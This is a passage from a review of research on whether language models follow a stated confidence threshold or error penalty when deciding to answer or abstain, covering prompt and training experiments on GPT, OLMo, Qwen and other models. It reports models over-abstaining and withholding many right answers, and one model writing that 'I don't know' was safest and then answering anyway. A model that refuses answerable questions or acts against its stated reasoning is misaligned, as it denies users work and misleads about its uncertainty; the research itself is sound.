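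The article also reports how accurate the newer of OpenAI's two small models is when it has to answer, a figure missing from OpenAI's comparison of them. Given only the question, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. Told that only correct answers count, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong and declined 1.5%. Without that instruction, it therefore gave about 56 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 6 fewer right ones. If the decision to answer is treated as a confidence signal, its AUROC is about 0.73, towards the lower end of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature. GPT-5-mini can also answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction, though GPT-5-mini's abstentions had hidden this.

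### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty much further. Their test, RiskEval, deducts between 0.1 and 100 points for an error. A penalty of 10 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 91%, and a penalty of 100 to one of 99%.

The study tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard expert questions, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. For HLE and GSM8K, the study used 128 questions at each penalty. With so few questions, a change of two or three percentage points in the abstention rate could be noise, but a change from 5% to 50% would be too large to be noise.

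The prompt tells the model it is a "careful expert test-taker", states the points and asks for an answer with a numerical confidence. Wang and colleagues could then compare each decision with the best choice given the model's stated confidence. A model that reports 86% confidence should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain when it is 10.

Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. The models' stated confidence also hardly changed, as it should, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. The next table covers penalties of 10 and above. "Match" is the share of decisions that agree with the model's stated confidence.

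| Model | GPQA: average confidence | GPQA: match | HLE: average confidence | HLE: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 42% | 89% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 16% | 67% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68% | 0.5% | 51% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 83% | 16% | 76% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 92% | 21% | 94% | 49% |

GPT-5-nano on GPQA is the clearest case. Its confidence was almost never high enough to justify an answer at these penalties, so it should have declined nearly every question, but it declined only about one in 200. The rate at which its decisions matched its confidence is therefore nearly equal to its abstention rate.

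A high match does not guarantee good behaviour either. Qwen3-Next Thinking has the best figure on HLE because it reported 94% confidence on average, which was often enough to justify answering, but it was right only about 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that models have useful information about their own uncertainty and fail to act on it. That argument fits GPQA, where several models' confidence was close to their accuracy, but on HLE the confidence itself was badly wrong. A rule outside the model that applied the threshold to the same reported confidence would have scored better, but every model's score would still have been negative.

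On GSM8K, a flat abstention rate is mostly the right behaviour, because the better models get at least 96% of problems right and should answer even at a penalty of 20. GPT-5-nano shows that judging a model by its stated confidence can mislead. Its stated confidence averaged 81%, but it was right about 97% of the time, and it scored slightly better by answering almost everything than it would have by acting on its stated confidence. It may have had a more accurate estimate that it did not express. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since they had no access to the commercial models' internal probabilities.

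The prompt's wording is also a problem. It offers "ABSTAIN" as a reply worth 0 points, but the next sentence begins "Provide your best answer", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the model to use its confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was not confident enough. This made almost no difference, which weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it, because the second prompt still asked for a best answer. Neither prompt defined "confident enough" for a given penalty, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence.

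### GPT-4o and a threshold in the prompt

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) removed that step by stating the threshold as a percentage. They worked mainly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, and turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test that the model had to answer with a single digit. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

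In the first phase, before GPT-4o was given any chance to abstain, it answered 1,000 questions with four options each. The researchers recorded its confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the option it chose. They then used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities so that they roughly matched the model's accuracy. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

The second phase added abstaining as a fifth option but stated no threshold. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any alternative the researchers tried. The alternatives were the question's difficulty, how easily Wikipedia searches turned up related text, and the question's subject and phrasing. This result counts against the suspicion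 that a model abstains only because a question looks like one it should decline.

From these choices Kumaran and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. That figure is uncertain, because when they fitted the choices to confidence alone, their coefficients implied 56%. The prompt also encouraged caution, so neither figure shows GPT-4o's natural level of it. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o also switched from abstaining to answering gradually. On the 77% estimate, it would still decline about a quarter of the questions on which its confidence was 97%.

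All this abstention raised accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% to 69.1% on the questions GPT-4o answered. Per 100 questions, it got 30 right and 13 wrong, compared with about 28 right and 16 wrong if it had declined the same number at random. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its rescaled probabilities, a signal good enough for GPT-4o to have answered the same number of questions with over 90% accuracy. Either its decisions used little of the information in those probabilities, or the AUROC measures something easier than telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The second seems likely, because for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, they report an AUROC of 0.81 from the same rescaling step but elsewhere only 0.62 for predicting whether its answers were correct.

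In the phase closest to an operator's situation, the prompt stated a threshold t, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. It told the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, to give the answer if the estimate was above t, and otherwise to reply "5", meaning that it wished to consult an oracle. (Another phase, in which they changed Gemma's internal signals directly, belongs with the methods that work on a model's activations.)

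GPT-4o did abstain more as t rose. If c is its confidence from the first phase, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

t₅₀ = 1.8 × c − 97.6

with everything in per cent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have t₅₀ = c. At 80% confidence GPT-4o's balance point was about 46%, so a stated threshold of 46% was already enough to make it decline half of these questions. The fitted curve around t₅₀ gives its chance of abstaining at other settings:

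| GPT-4o's confidence | t = 0 | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| 80% | 18% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| 95% | 9% | 32% | 51% | 63% |

Abstention rises with the threshold along each row and falls with confidence down each column, as an operator would want. But the abstention rates themselves are wrong. At t = 0 the instruction amounts to answering everything, yet GPT-4o would decline 42% of the questions on which it is 60% confident. At t = 90% it would decline most of the questions on which it is 95% confident.

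The caution also did little to improve reliability. Accuracy on answered questions rose by about 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. At that rate, starting from 64%, it would reach about 74% at a threshold of 90%.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. Another possible explanation is the prompt's fifth option, which was to ask an oracle described as knowing all the correct answers. Someone who is 80% sure and can consult a perfect adviser without penalty might sensibly do so whatever threshold they have been given.

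The other models needed different handling. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. The researchers adopted one that produced a 100% abstention rate. It means the same as the original but replaces "if you are more than T % confident" with "should your confidence be above" the threshold.

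DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model came closest to weighting confidence and threshold equally. The multiplier in front of c in its formula was 1.05, compared with 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Alibaba's Qwen 80B and 0.66 for Gemma. Given the same second-phase prompt, these four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of questions. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Their conclusion that confidence drives abstention in every model they examined therefore applies only to models that had already abstained more often than Llama did.

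### Why the results differ

| | Kalai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Factual recall, free answer | Expert, science and school mathematics questions | Factual recall, four options |
| What the prompt states | Credit for abstaining | Penalty for an error | Threshold in per cent |
| Result of abstaining | Part of a point | No points | Help from an oracle |
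| Abstention as stakes rise | Rises, with one exception | Almost flat | Rises |

Kalai and colleagues used leading models of the time, while most of the ten in RiskEval were smaller or cheaper, but something other than the choice of model must account for much of the difference in results. GPT-5-mini was tested in both experiments. On SimpleQA, it declined 63% of the questions when told nothing about stakes. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, it declined at most about a quarter, unless it also declined questions on which it reported high confidence. It had more reason to abstain on HLE, because the questions are far harder.

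The type of question may partly explain GPT-5-mini's behaviour. A SimpleQA question asks for a name or a date, which a model either recalls or doesn't, so "I don't know" is a natural reply. An expert problem calls for a worked solution, which always ends with an answer. This explanation is plausible but only a guess, because none of the experiments varied the type of question while keeping the prompt fixed.

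The evidence that wording matters is firmer. Gemma's response to the threshold went from weak to strong when the researchers rephrased one instruction without changing its meaning. So asking for a "best answer" could suppress abstention in RiskEval, and offering an oracle could inflate it for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues show that, under two closely related prompts, ten models didn't turn uncertainty into decisions that suit the risk. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that models lack the ability to do so.

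Whether the rule rewards abstention or penalises errors seems to matter less, since the side test by Kalai and colleagues found little difference, though it was small and covered only their own models. It may matter more whether the rule gives points or a percentage. With points alone, the model has to work out the threshold before it can compare its confidence with it. RiskEval required this and found the weakest response. None of these groups checked this explanation by giving one model all three prompts on the same questions.

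The results also conflict less than the abstention rates suggest. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose, but too little to keep any of the four models' scores above zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Wang and colleagues found heavy losses at penalties of 10 and above on their two harder benchmarks. In both experiments, the models answered far too often when the penalty for errors was high. GPT-4o abstained far more readily, but it declined many questions it would have got right, and its accuracy still fell well short of high thresholds.

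### Using a stated cost in practice

The most dependable effect is at the bottom of the penalty scale, where models are told to guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining almost entirely, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37 right answers per 100 to 46. A quiz app operator can therefore use it to recover right answers that a cautious model would otherwise withhold, at least when users type free-form questions. GPT-4o's multiple-choice results show that even this doesn't always work.

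A threshold of 0.5 also gave real gains, with Grok 4 improving by 20 points. But an operator cannot assume that answers will be as accurate as the threshold in the prompt. The company with the drug-information line could write "90%" in its instructions and get more abstentions, but judging by these experiments, the remaining answers would not be 90% accurate. Setting a higher threshold would not be enough to fix this for GPT-4o, which gained only about one point of accuracy for every 10 points on the threshold. The threshold would reach 100% long before the model's accuracy reached 90%.

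Since wording matters so much, an operator should try several phrasings on a sample of its own questions. It can check whether abstention rises with the threshold by counting refusals, but it needs an answer key to check whether the remaining answers are accurate enough. This costs little. The whole experiment by Kalai and colleagues cost $2,779, including $154 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a phrasing that works for one model may fail on the next, as GPT-4o's phrasing did on Gemma, so the operator would have to repeat the test with each new version.

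These experiments provide little evidence about side effects. Stated confidence in RiskEval didn't change with the penalty, which is reassuring because an operator who shows that confidence to users would not distort it by raising the penalty. There is no evidence about speculation, since all three experiments, like AA-Omniscience, lack a category for marked guesses. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to extend the method to phrases such as "I would guess".

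All the models in these experiments are older than Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Kalai and colleagues published their code, so anyone with access to the newer models could test them at the same four thresholds.

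## Offering an "I abstain" reply to open models

The experiments on large models could not fully separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of mentioning abstention. In November 2026, Moon, an independent researcher, separately varied the threshold and whether an abstention reply was offered, using the same questions. Offering the reply had a very large effect on how often small open models abstained, while changing the threshold had almost none.

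### The experiment

Moon tested four families of open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. They have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Their developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies from different stages of training. Moon used three from each family: one saved after training on example replies, one saved after training on preferences between replies, and the released model. The 12 checkpoints are far from independent, because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 were trained with nearly the same recipe in these stages.

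Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to very obscure. Every question had a known answer, so the only reason to abstain was not knowing it. When prompted never to abstain, the checkpoints got between 35% and 61% of the questions right.

The other prompts used the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives credit for abstaining. At t = 0.75 it reads "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and says that an abstention counts as 75% correct. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a line after the rule: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." A larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.

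### The line against the threshold

The table gives abstention rates on those 500 questions, for all 12 checkpoints together and for two of the released models.

| Threshold stated | All 12, without the line | All 12, with the line | OLMo 3, without | OLMo 3, with | Tulu 3, without | Tulu 3, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% | 12% | 58% | 2% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% | 80% | 97% | 8% | 82% |
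| 0.75 | 20% | 91% | 70% | 97% | 4% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% | 68% | 98% | 3% | 78% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, and abstention rose by no more than 2.4 points in any checkpoint. Without the line, the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered more often as the penalty for errors increased. It is unclear why.

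The models abstained more often when given a rule. Without the line, abstention rose from 4% with no rule to 24% at t = 0.5, and with the line it rose from 54% to 93%. Changing the number in the rule made no useful difference.

The checkpoints behaved much the same at all three thresholds, although someone who ran only the condition with the line and t = 0.75 could easily conclude that they take a threshold seriously. In that condition they abstained on 91% of questions and got 84% of their answers right, against 47% when they had to answer everything. At 0.5 they answered 7 questions in 100, withholding roughly 40 right answers per 100 questions from an operator who would have accepted an even chance of error. At 0.9 they answered 8 in 100 and got 81% of those right, which misses the target. Their average scores on the penalty scale were about +5, +3 and −5 points per 100 questions at thresholds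 of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, close to the zero that a program would score by never answering.

### Declining at 0.5 and answering at 0.9

Individual decisions can change while the average stays flat, so Moon also followed each question from one threshold to the next. This checked the rule that a model must not answer a question at a stricter threshold after declining it at a looser one.

Without the line, Moon compared decisions at five thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99. The released OLMo 3 broke the rule at least once on 40% of the questions, and the two earlier OLMo 3 checkpoints did so on 30% and 37%. The average over all 12 was 13.5%. OLMo 2's checkpoints broke it on fewer than 3%, but this is little evidence of consistency, because they answered nearly every question at every threshold and a model that always answers cannot break the rule. With the line, at most 7.6% of questions failed the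 check, but that is also little evidence, because the checkpoints declined nearly everything.

Reversals don't prove that a model ignores the threshold. Changing the number in the prompt might also change the model's confidence in its answer, and the experiment can't rule this out. Many decisions may also be so close that any small change to the prompt can reverse them. Moon found some support for this by drawing five replies from OLMo 3 to the same prompt for each of 100 questions; all five made the same decision on only 45. But close decisions should reverse about equally often in both directions, so they don't explain why abstention fell overall as the threshold rose. Whatever the cause, the setting isn't working for an operator if the model abstains on a question under the lenient setting but answers it under the strict one.

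### Telling the model how likely it is to be right

One possible explanation for these models' failure is that they lack an estimate of how likely their answers are to be right. Moon tested this by supplying one.

For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model the question and the answer it had given when it had to guess. The prompt also included a probability that this answer was correct and repeated the scoring rule. Moon set this probability to values between 20% and 95%, regardless of whether the answer was actually correct. The model only had to choose between two letters, one for giving the answer and one for abstaining, and Moon measured the probability G that it put on giving the answer.

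With a supplied probability of 60, 70, 80 or 85%, a model that follows the rule answers at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9. At 20, 40 or 95% it does the same thing at both. Moon's measure of response is therefore

response = average of [G at t = 0.5 − G at t = 0.9] over 60, 70, 80 and 85%, minus the same average over 20, 40 and 95%

The subtraction removes the effect of any general caution that a higher threshold causes. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the best, the released OLMo 3, scored 0.093.

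The measure gives a low score to a model that switches gradually from abstaining to answering. Such a model could score only 0.22, or 0.05 if it switched even more gradually, even if its balance points (the supplied probabilities at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain) were exactly right. Moon therefore also estimated the balance points. For the released OLMo 3, they were 55%, 64% and 68% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, so the balance point rose by only 13 points when the threshold rose by 40. On the fitted curves, the model's chance of giving an answer with a supplied probability of 80% fell from 76% at a threshold of 50% to 64% at a threshold of 90%, when it should have fallen from 100% to zero. Tulu 3's balance points fell as the threshold rose, and OLMo 2's decisions barely depended on the supplied probability.

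Comparing 80 with 90 takes no knowledge of the question's subject. Supplying the probability still didn't solve the problem, so poor self-knowledge was not the only cause. The evidence is clearest for OLMo 3, whose decisions followed the supplied number much more closely than its own assessment of the answer. The decisions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about equally on both, so their own poor estimates may still have interfered.

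The models also showed some ability to compare two numbers. When Moon removed the question and described only "a quiz question" with a candidate answer, the average response rose to 0.18, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of hard science questions. They refused 93% to 99% of the time when offered the same stakes as a plain gamble, with no question to answer.

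That suggests the difficulty lies in combining the steps. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer, estimate its confidence and decide in three separate queries, its average score on the science questions rose from −3.2 to about −0.05 per question, with a penalty of 8 points for each error. But across the six models tested, splitting the task slightly lowered scores when the penalty for errors was small, so some of the gain probably came from refusing more in general.

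### The effect of wording

Moon tried several other versions of the instruction at t = 0.75. These are the average abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints.

| Instruction | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
| Lose 3 points for an error, get 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
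| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you don't know (no threshold) | 55% |
| The rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Six of these seven paraphrases state the same threshold, yet abstention ranges from 9% to 91%. The seventh states no threshold and produced more abstention than five of the other six. The released OLMo 3 is an extreme case, answering 2% of the questions under the paraphrase that offers 0.75 points for "I don't know" and 93% under the one that only says to abstain. It also answered more questions as the penalty for an error rose, when it should have answered fewer. It answered 40% with a penalty of 1 point, 42% with 3 points and 46% with 4 points, so this mistake isn't limited to one wording of the rule.

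The "I abstain" line both names a reply and forbids any other kind. Moon's design can't fully separate the two, but naming the reply probably accounts for most of the effect. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it.

Other researchers have found that giving models an explicit way to abstain can have a large effect, which varies between models. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. On PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic problems, and three models chose it about a third of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" had nearly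 the same effect, so the option didn't have to mean abstention for the models to choose it.

Ling and colleagues conclude that this abstention is largely an artefact of the prompt, because the models got about 66% of the abandoned problems right once the "Unknown" option was removed. That somewhat overstates the case, because guessing alone gets 50% on true-or-false problems. A model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed the rest would score about 66%, and "Unknown" may have been an honest reply to the two thirds it couldn't solve.

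Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared the effects of wording and stakes. They removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics problems that models had reliably solved before, and counted how often the models still picked a wrong one. Gemini 3 Flash did so between 9% and 10% of the time whether an error lost it half a point, 1 point or 2 points, but 31% of the time when the prompt stated the penalty without mentioning that all the options might be wrong. However, a right answer earned 4 points, so these penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of only 11% to 33%, and a model that had noticed the missing option should abstain at any of them.

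Moon's result seems to conflict with that of Zong and colleagues, who found that the reward for abstaining, which is t in Moon's prompts, had more effect than anything else they varied. Moon's explanation is that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That fits moderate rewards, but the amount can matter when it is extremely large. With 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points increased the share to 78%, while raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 left it at 47%.

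### Larger models and the ceiling

The most obvious objection to Moon's main result is that abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. The results without the line partly address this, since abstention there started at 24% and still fell. Eight more open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, address it better because several of them abstained much less when given the line. The table shows six of the eight. The last column gives the response to a supplied probability, measured on only 20 questions for the four smaller models.

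| Model | Abstention without the line, t = 0.75 | With the line, t = 0.5 | With the line, t = 0.9 | Response to a supplied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 25% | 39% | 39% | 0.10 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 16% | 38% | 41% | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 50% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17% | 63% | 66% | 0.46 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 97% | 98% | 0.25 |

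The first four models had plenty of room to abstain more often at the higher threshold, but none did so by more than 3.4 points. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 applied the threshold fairly well when the prompt supplied a probability, but hardly applied it to their own answers.

Adding the line can sharply lower a model's score. Under the plain rule at t = 0.75, OLMo 2 32B scored about +33 points per 100 questions, by far the best result in the study. With the line, it declined almost everything and scored about +1. An evaluation that treated abstention as good behaviour would have counted this as a great improvement. The same risk appears in *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, where an instruction to abstain helped on unanswerable questions but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

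### How far the results reach

The largest models Moon tested have 32 billion parameters, and in three families the larger model responded better to a supplied probability than the smaller one. Leading commercial models abstained more as Kalai and colleagues raised the threshold, so they may not ignore it as completely as Moon's models do. All of Moon's questions were short and factual, and the results could differ for long answers that contain many claims.

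Abstentions are hard to count without the line, because a model might discuss the question at length without answering it. Qwen3-30B counted many such replies as abstentions, and they made up nearly all of the abstentions it found for OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. A simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost no abstentions for those three families. Qwen3-30B was the better judge, agreeing with checked human labels on 97% of a random sample, compared with 84% for the program.

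The choice of grader hardly affects the figures with the line, where models nearly always declare their abstentions. Without the line, it greatly affects the results on whether models decline the right questions. Moon compared the models' choices with P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. Under Qwen3-30B's grading, the models on average withheld somewhat more right answers than selection by P(True) would have, but the result changed with the checkpoint and with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts. Moon calls the comparison fragile and draws no firm conclusion.

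This is also one person's study, and although Moon fixed the main hypotheses before grading and released the code, the record of that plan is largely Moon's own, with a single outside timestamp. Still, modest errors in grading or sampling couldn't produce a gap as large as the one between 91% and 20%. Repeating the experiment on current commercial models would cost little, and the most useful part to repeat would be the supplied probability, which needs no answer key.

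### What an evaluation has to report

An evaluation should report the abstention rate at several thresholds, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. It should also report the rate when the prompt offers abstention without a threshold, to show how much abstention comes from the offer alone. It should then give the share of questions that the model declines at a lenient threshold but answers at a stricter one. A low share is informative only if the model both answers and abstains reasonably often.

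The evaluation also has to report which questions the model answers and compare them with the same number of questions chosen another way. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the released OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time at t = 0.75, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. Moon adds that researchers should state how they count abstentions and check important results with a second method.

To be useful to an operator, the list should include the replies the prompt permits and a rewording of the instruction. A prompt that allows only an answer or "I abstain" rules out a guess marked as a guess, so the operator would have no control over speculation even if the model followed its threshold perfectly.

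## Training models to abstain at a requested threshold

If prompting can't make a model follow a threshold, a developer can try training it to. The earliest work of this kind taught models a single boundary between answering and declining. R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2024) builds training examples around the apparent limits of a model's knowledge, so that the model learns to express uncertainty about what it doesn't know. Moon lists two other projects from the same year that taught models to decline questions they could not answer.

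The developer decides where the edge lies when preparing the examples, and an operator can't move it afterwards.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

Other kinds of training can make models less willing to abstain. When developers teach models to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a program awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An abstention earns the same as an error, so this reward encourages guessing, just as accuracy grading does.

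In 2025 Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, such as when information is missing or the question rests on a false premise. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) cites it as evidence that reasoning training can reduce abstention, and that reasoning models often give a definite answer even when they express doubt in their reasoning.

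In an example from Mohamadi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 faced a 5-point penalty for a wrong answer to a problem about two salaries. It wrote that the problem didn't say how much one salary had risen and that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then answered 99,076.92. The answer key counts this as wrong, although it is the right total if both salaries rose by 40%. In the same study, 11 models faced penalties of up to 100 points on 1,273 medical exam questions, and none abstained. On harder science questions, some models abstained more as the penalty rose. GPT-4o's abstention rate went from 5% with no penalty to 21% at 100 points.

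Moon's November 2026 results include a newer comparison, on questions that do have answers. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35 of 100 questions and the ordinary version on 69. The 35 overstates how often the reasoning version declined to answer, because it includes 17 questions on which the model ran out of space before finishing, which Moon counts as abstaining. The two versions differ in more than their reasoning training, so this is weak evidence about what caused the gap.

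A model should abstain on an unanswerable question at almost any threshold. AbstentionBench can therefore reveal a model that never abstains, but it can't show whether a model adjusts to the threshold an operator sets.

### Putting the threshold into the training prompt

One remedy is to state a threshold during training and reward the model accordingly. Wu and colleagues at ByteDance tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the usual penalty of t/(1 − t) points for an error, and rewarded the reply by that rule.

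The model didn't learn to follow the threshold. On problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, its rates of refusal and error hardly changed with t. It refused too much even at t = 0, where refusing gains nothing, and it often did worse than a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as t rose. Errors did become rarer during training, so someone looking only at error rates would think the training had worked.

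Mohamadi and colleagues found a milder form of the same failure. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, penalizing each error by a value λ that they drew from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with λ, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the abstention rates spanned 34 points.

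To explain this, they consider a model that ignores the stated penalty. Its average reward over the whole of training is

P(right) − λ̄ × P(wrong)

where λ̄ is the average penalty, here 3.6. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 would have exactly the same objective. So a model can do fairly well by learning one compromise level of caution, equivalent to a threshold of 78%, and training may settle there before the model discovers that the number in the prompt matters. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model at a fixed penalty of 3.6, it did slightly better than the adjustable one.

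The same reasoning may explain why Wu and colleagues' model refused so much at t = 0. They drew t evenly between 0 and 1, so the penalty, t/(1 − t), was above 9 for one prompt in ten and above 99 for one in a hundred. Its average over that range is infinite. A model that ignored t would therefore do best to refuse nearly everything, although the training algorithm rescales rewards, which would weaken the effect.

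Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe another way the threshold can stop affecting training. The training algorithm samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention earns 0. At t = 0.6, a right answer therefore scores +0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, while at t = 0.9 the scores are +0.1 and −0.9. A right answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one at any threshold, so t affects what the model learns only when the sampled replies include both answers and abstentions.

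Their own experiment is consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it on quiz questions at 0.65 and 0.85. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the training reward had followed the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points when the reward had used a fixed threshold of 0.75. The adjustable reward therefore did not visibly make the model more responsive to the threshold. Results varied a good deal between runs, and each run was short, at 504 questions, so longer training might do better.

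### Teaching by worked examples

Moon took a more direct approach and trained the model on examples of the right decision in each case. For 2,276 quiz questions, Moon estimated how likely the released OLMo 3 7B was to be right, using its P(True) rescaled on graded answers. When a training prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the example reply was the model's own answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. When the prompt gave no rule or told the model never to abstain, the example reply was always an answer.

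The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a looser threshold not seen in training. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9. On about 15% of questions, it declined at a looser threshold but answered at a stricter one. At 0.75, it withheld about 95% of the right answers that were above the threshold by Moon's estimates.

Moon suspects that the choice of training thresholds is the cause. Only 3.3% of the examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so the model had seen one threshold at which it should answer some questions and another at which it should answer almost none. Those examples gave it little information about what to do at 0.3 or 0.75.

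The learned caution also depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at 0.75 jumped from 1% to more than 93%. The same sentence had lowered abstention in models without this training, and the training did not prevent that effect. An operator who added a harmless line about style would disable the safeguard without noticing. When the prompt stated the rule as penalty points instead, the model answered between 32% and 42% of questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

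It is also unclear whether the model learned about its own knowledge. Moon trained a second copy of OLMo 3 on decisions based on another model's confidence, and this copy chose which questions to answer just as well as the first. Moon concludes that the training taught OLMo 3 which questions are hard for models in general.

Some of the later results are better. Moon trained another copy at four thresholds, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, a threshold not used in training. Its decisions were inconsistent on only 0.1% of questions. Compared with a program that never answers, it scored about 8 points more per 100 questions at 0.4 and about 5 more at 0.6, both also unseen. It failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, because at every unseen threshold its decisions matched the training rule for a neighbouring threshold at least as well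 as the rule for the requested one. An operator could tolerate that failure, but it matters more that at 0.75 the model again did no better than never answering, and that the line about short replies again brought coverage back to 93%.

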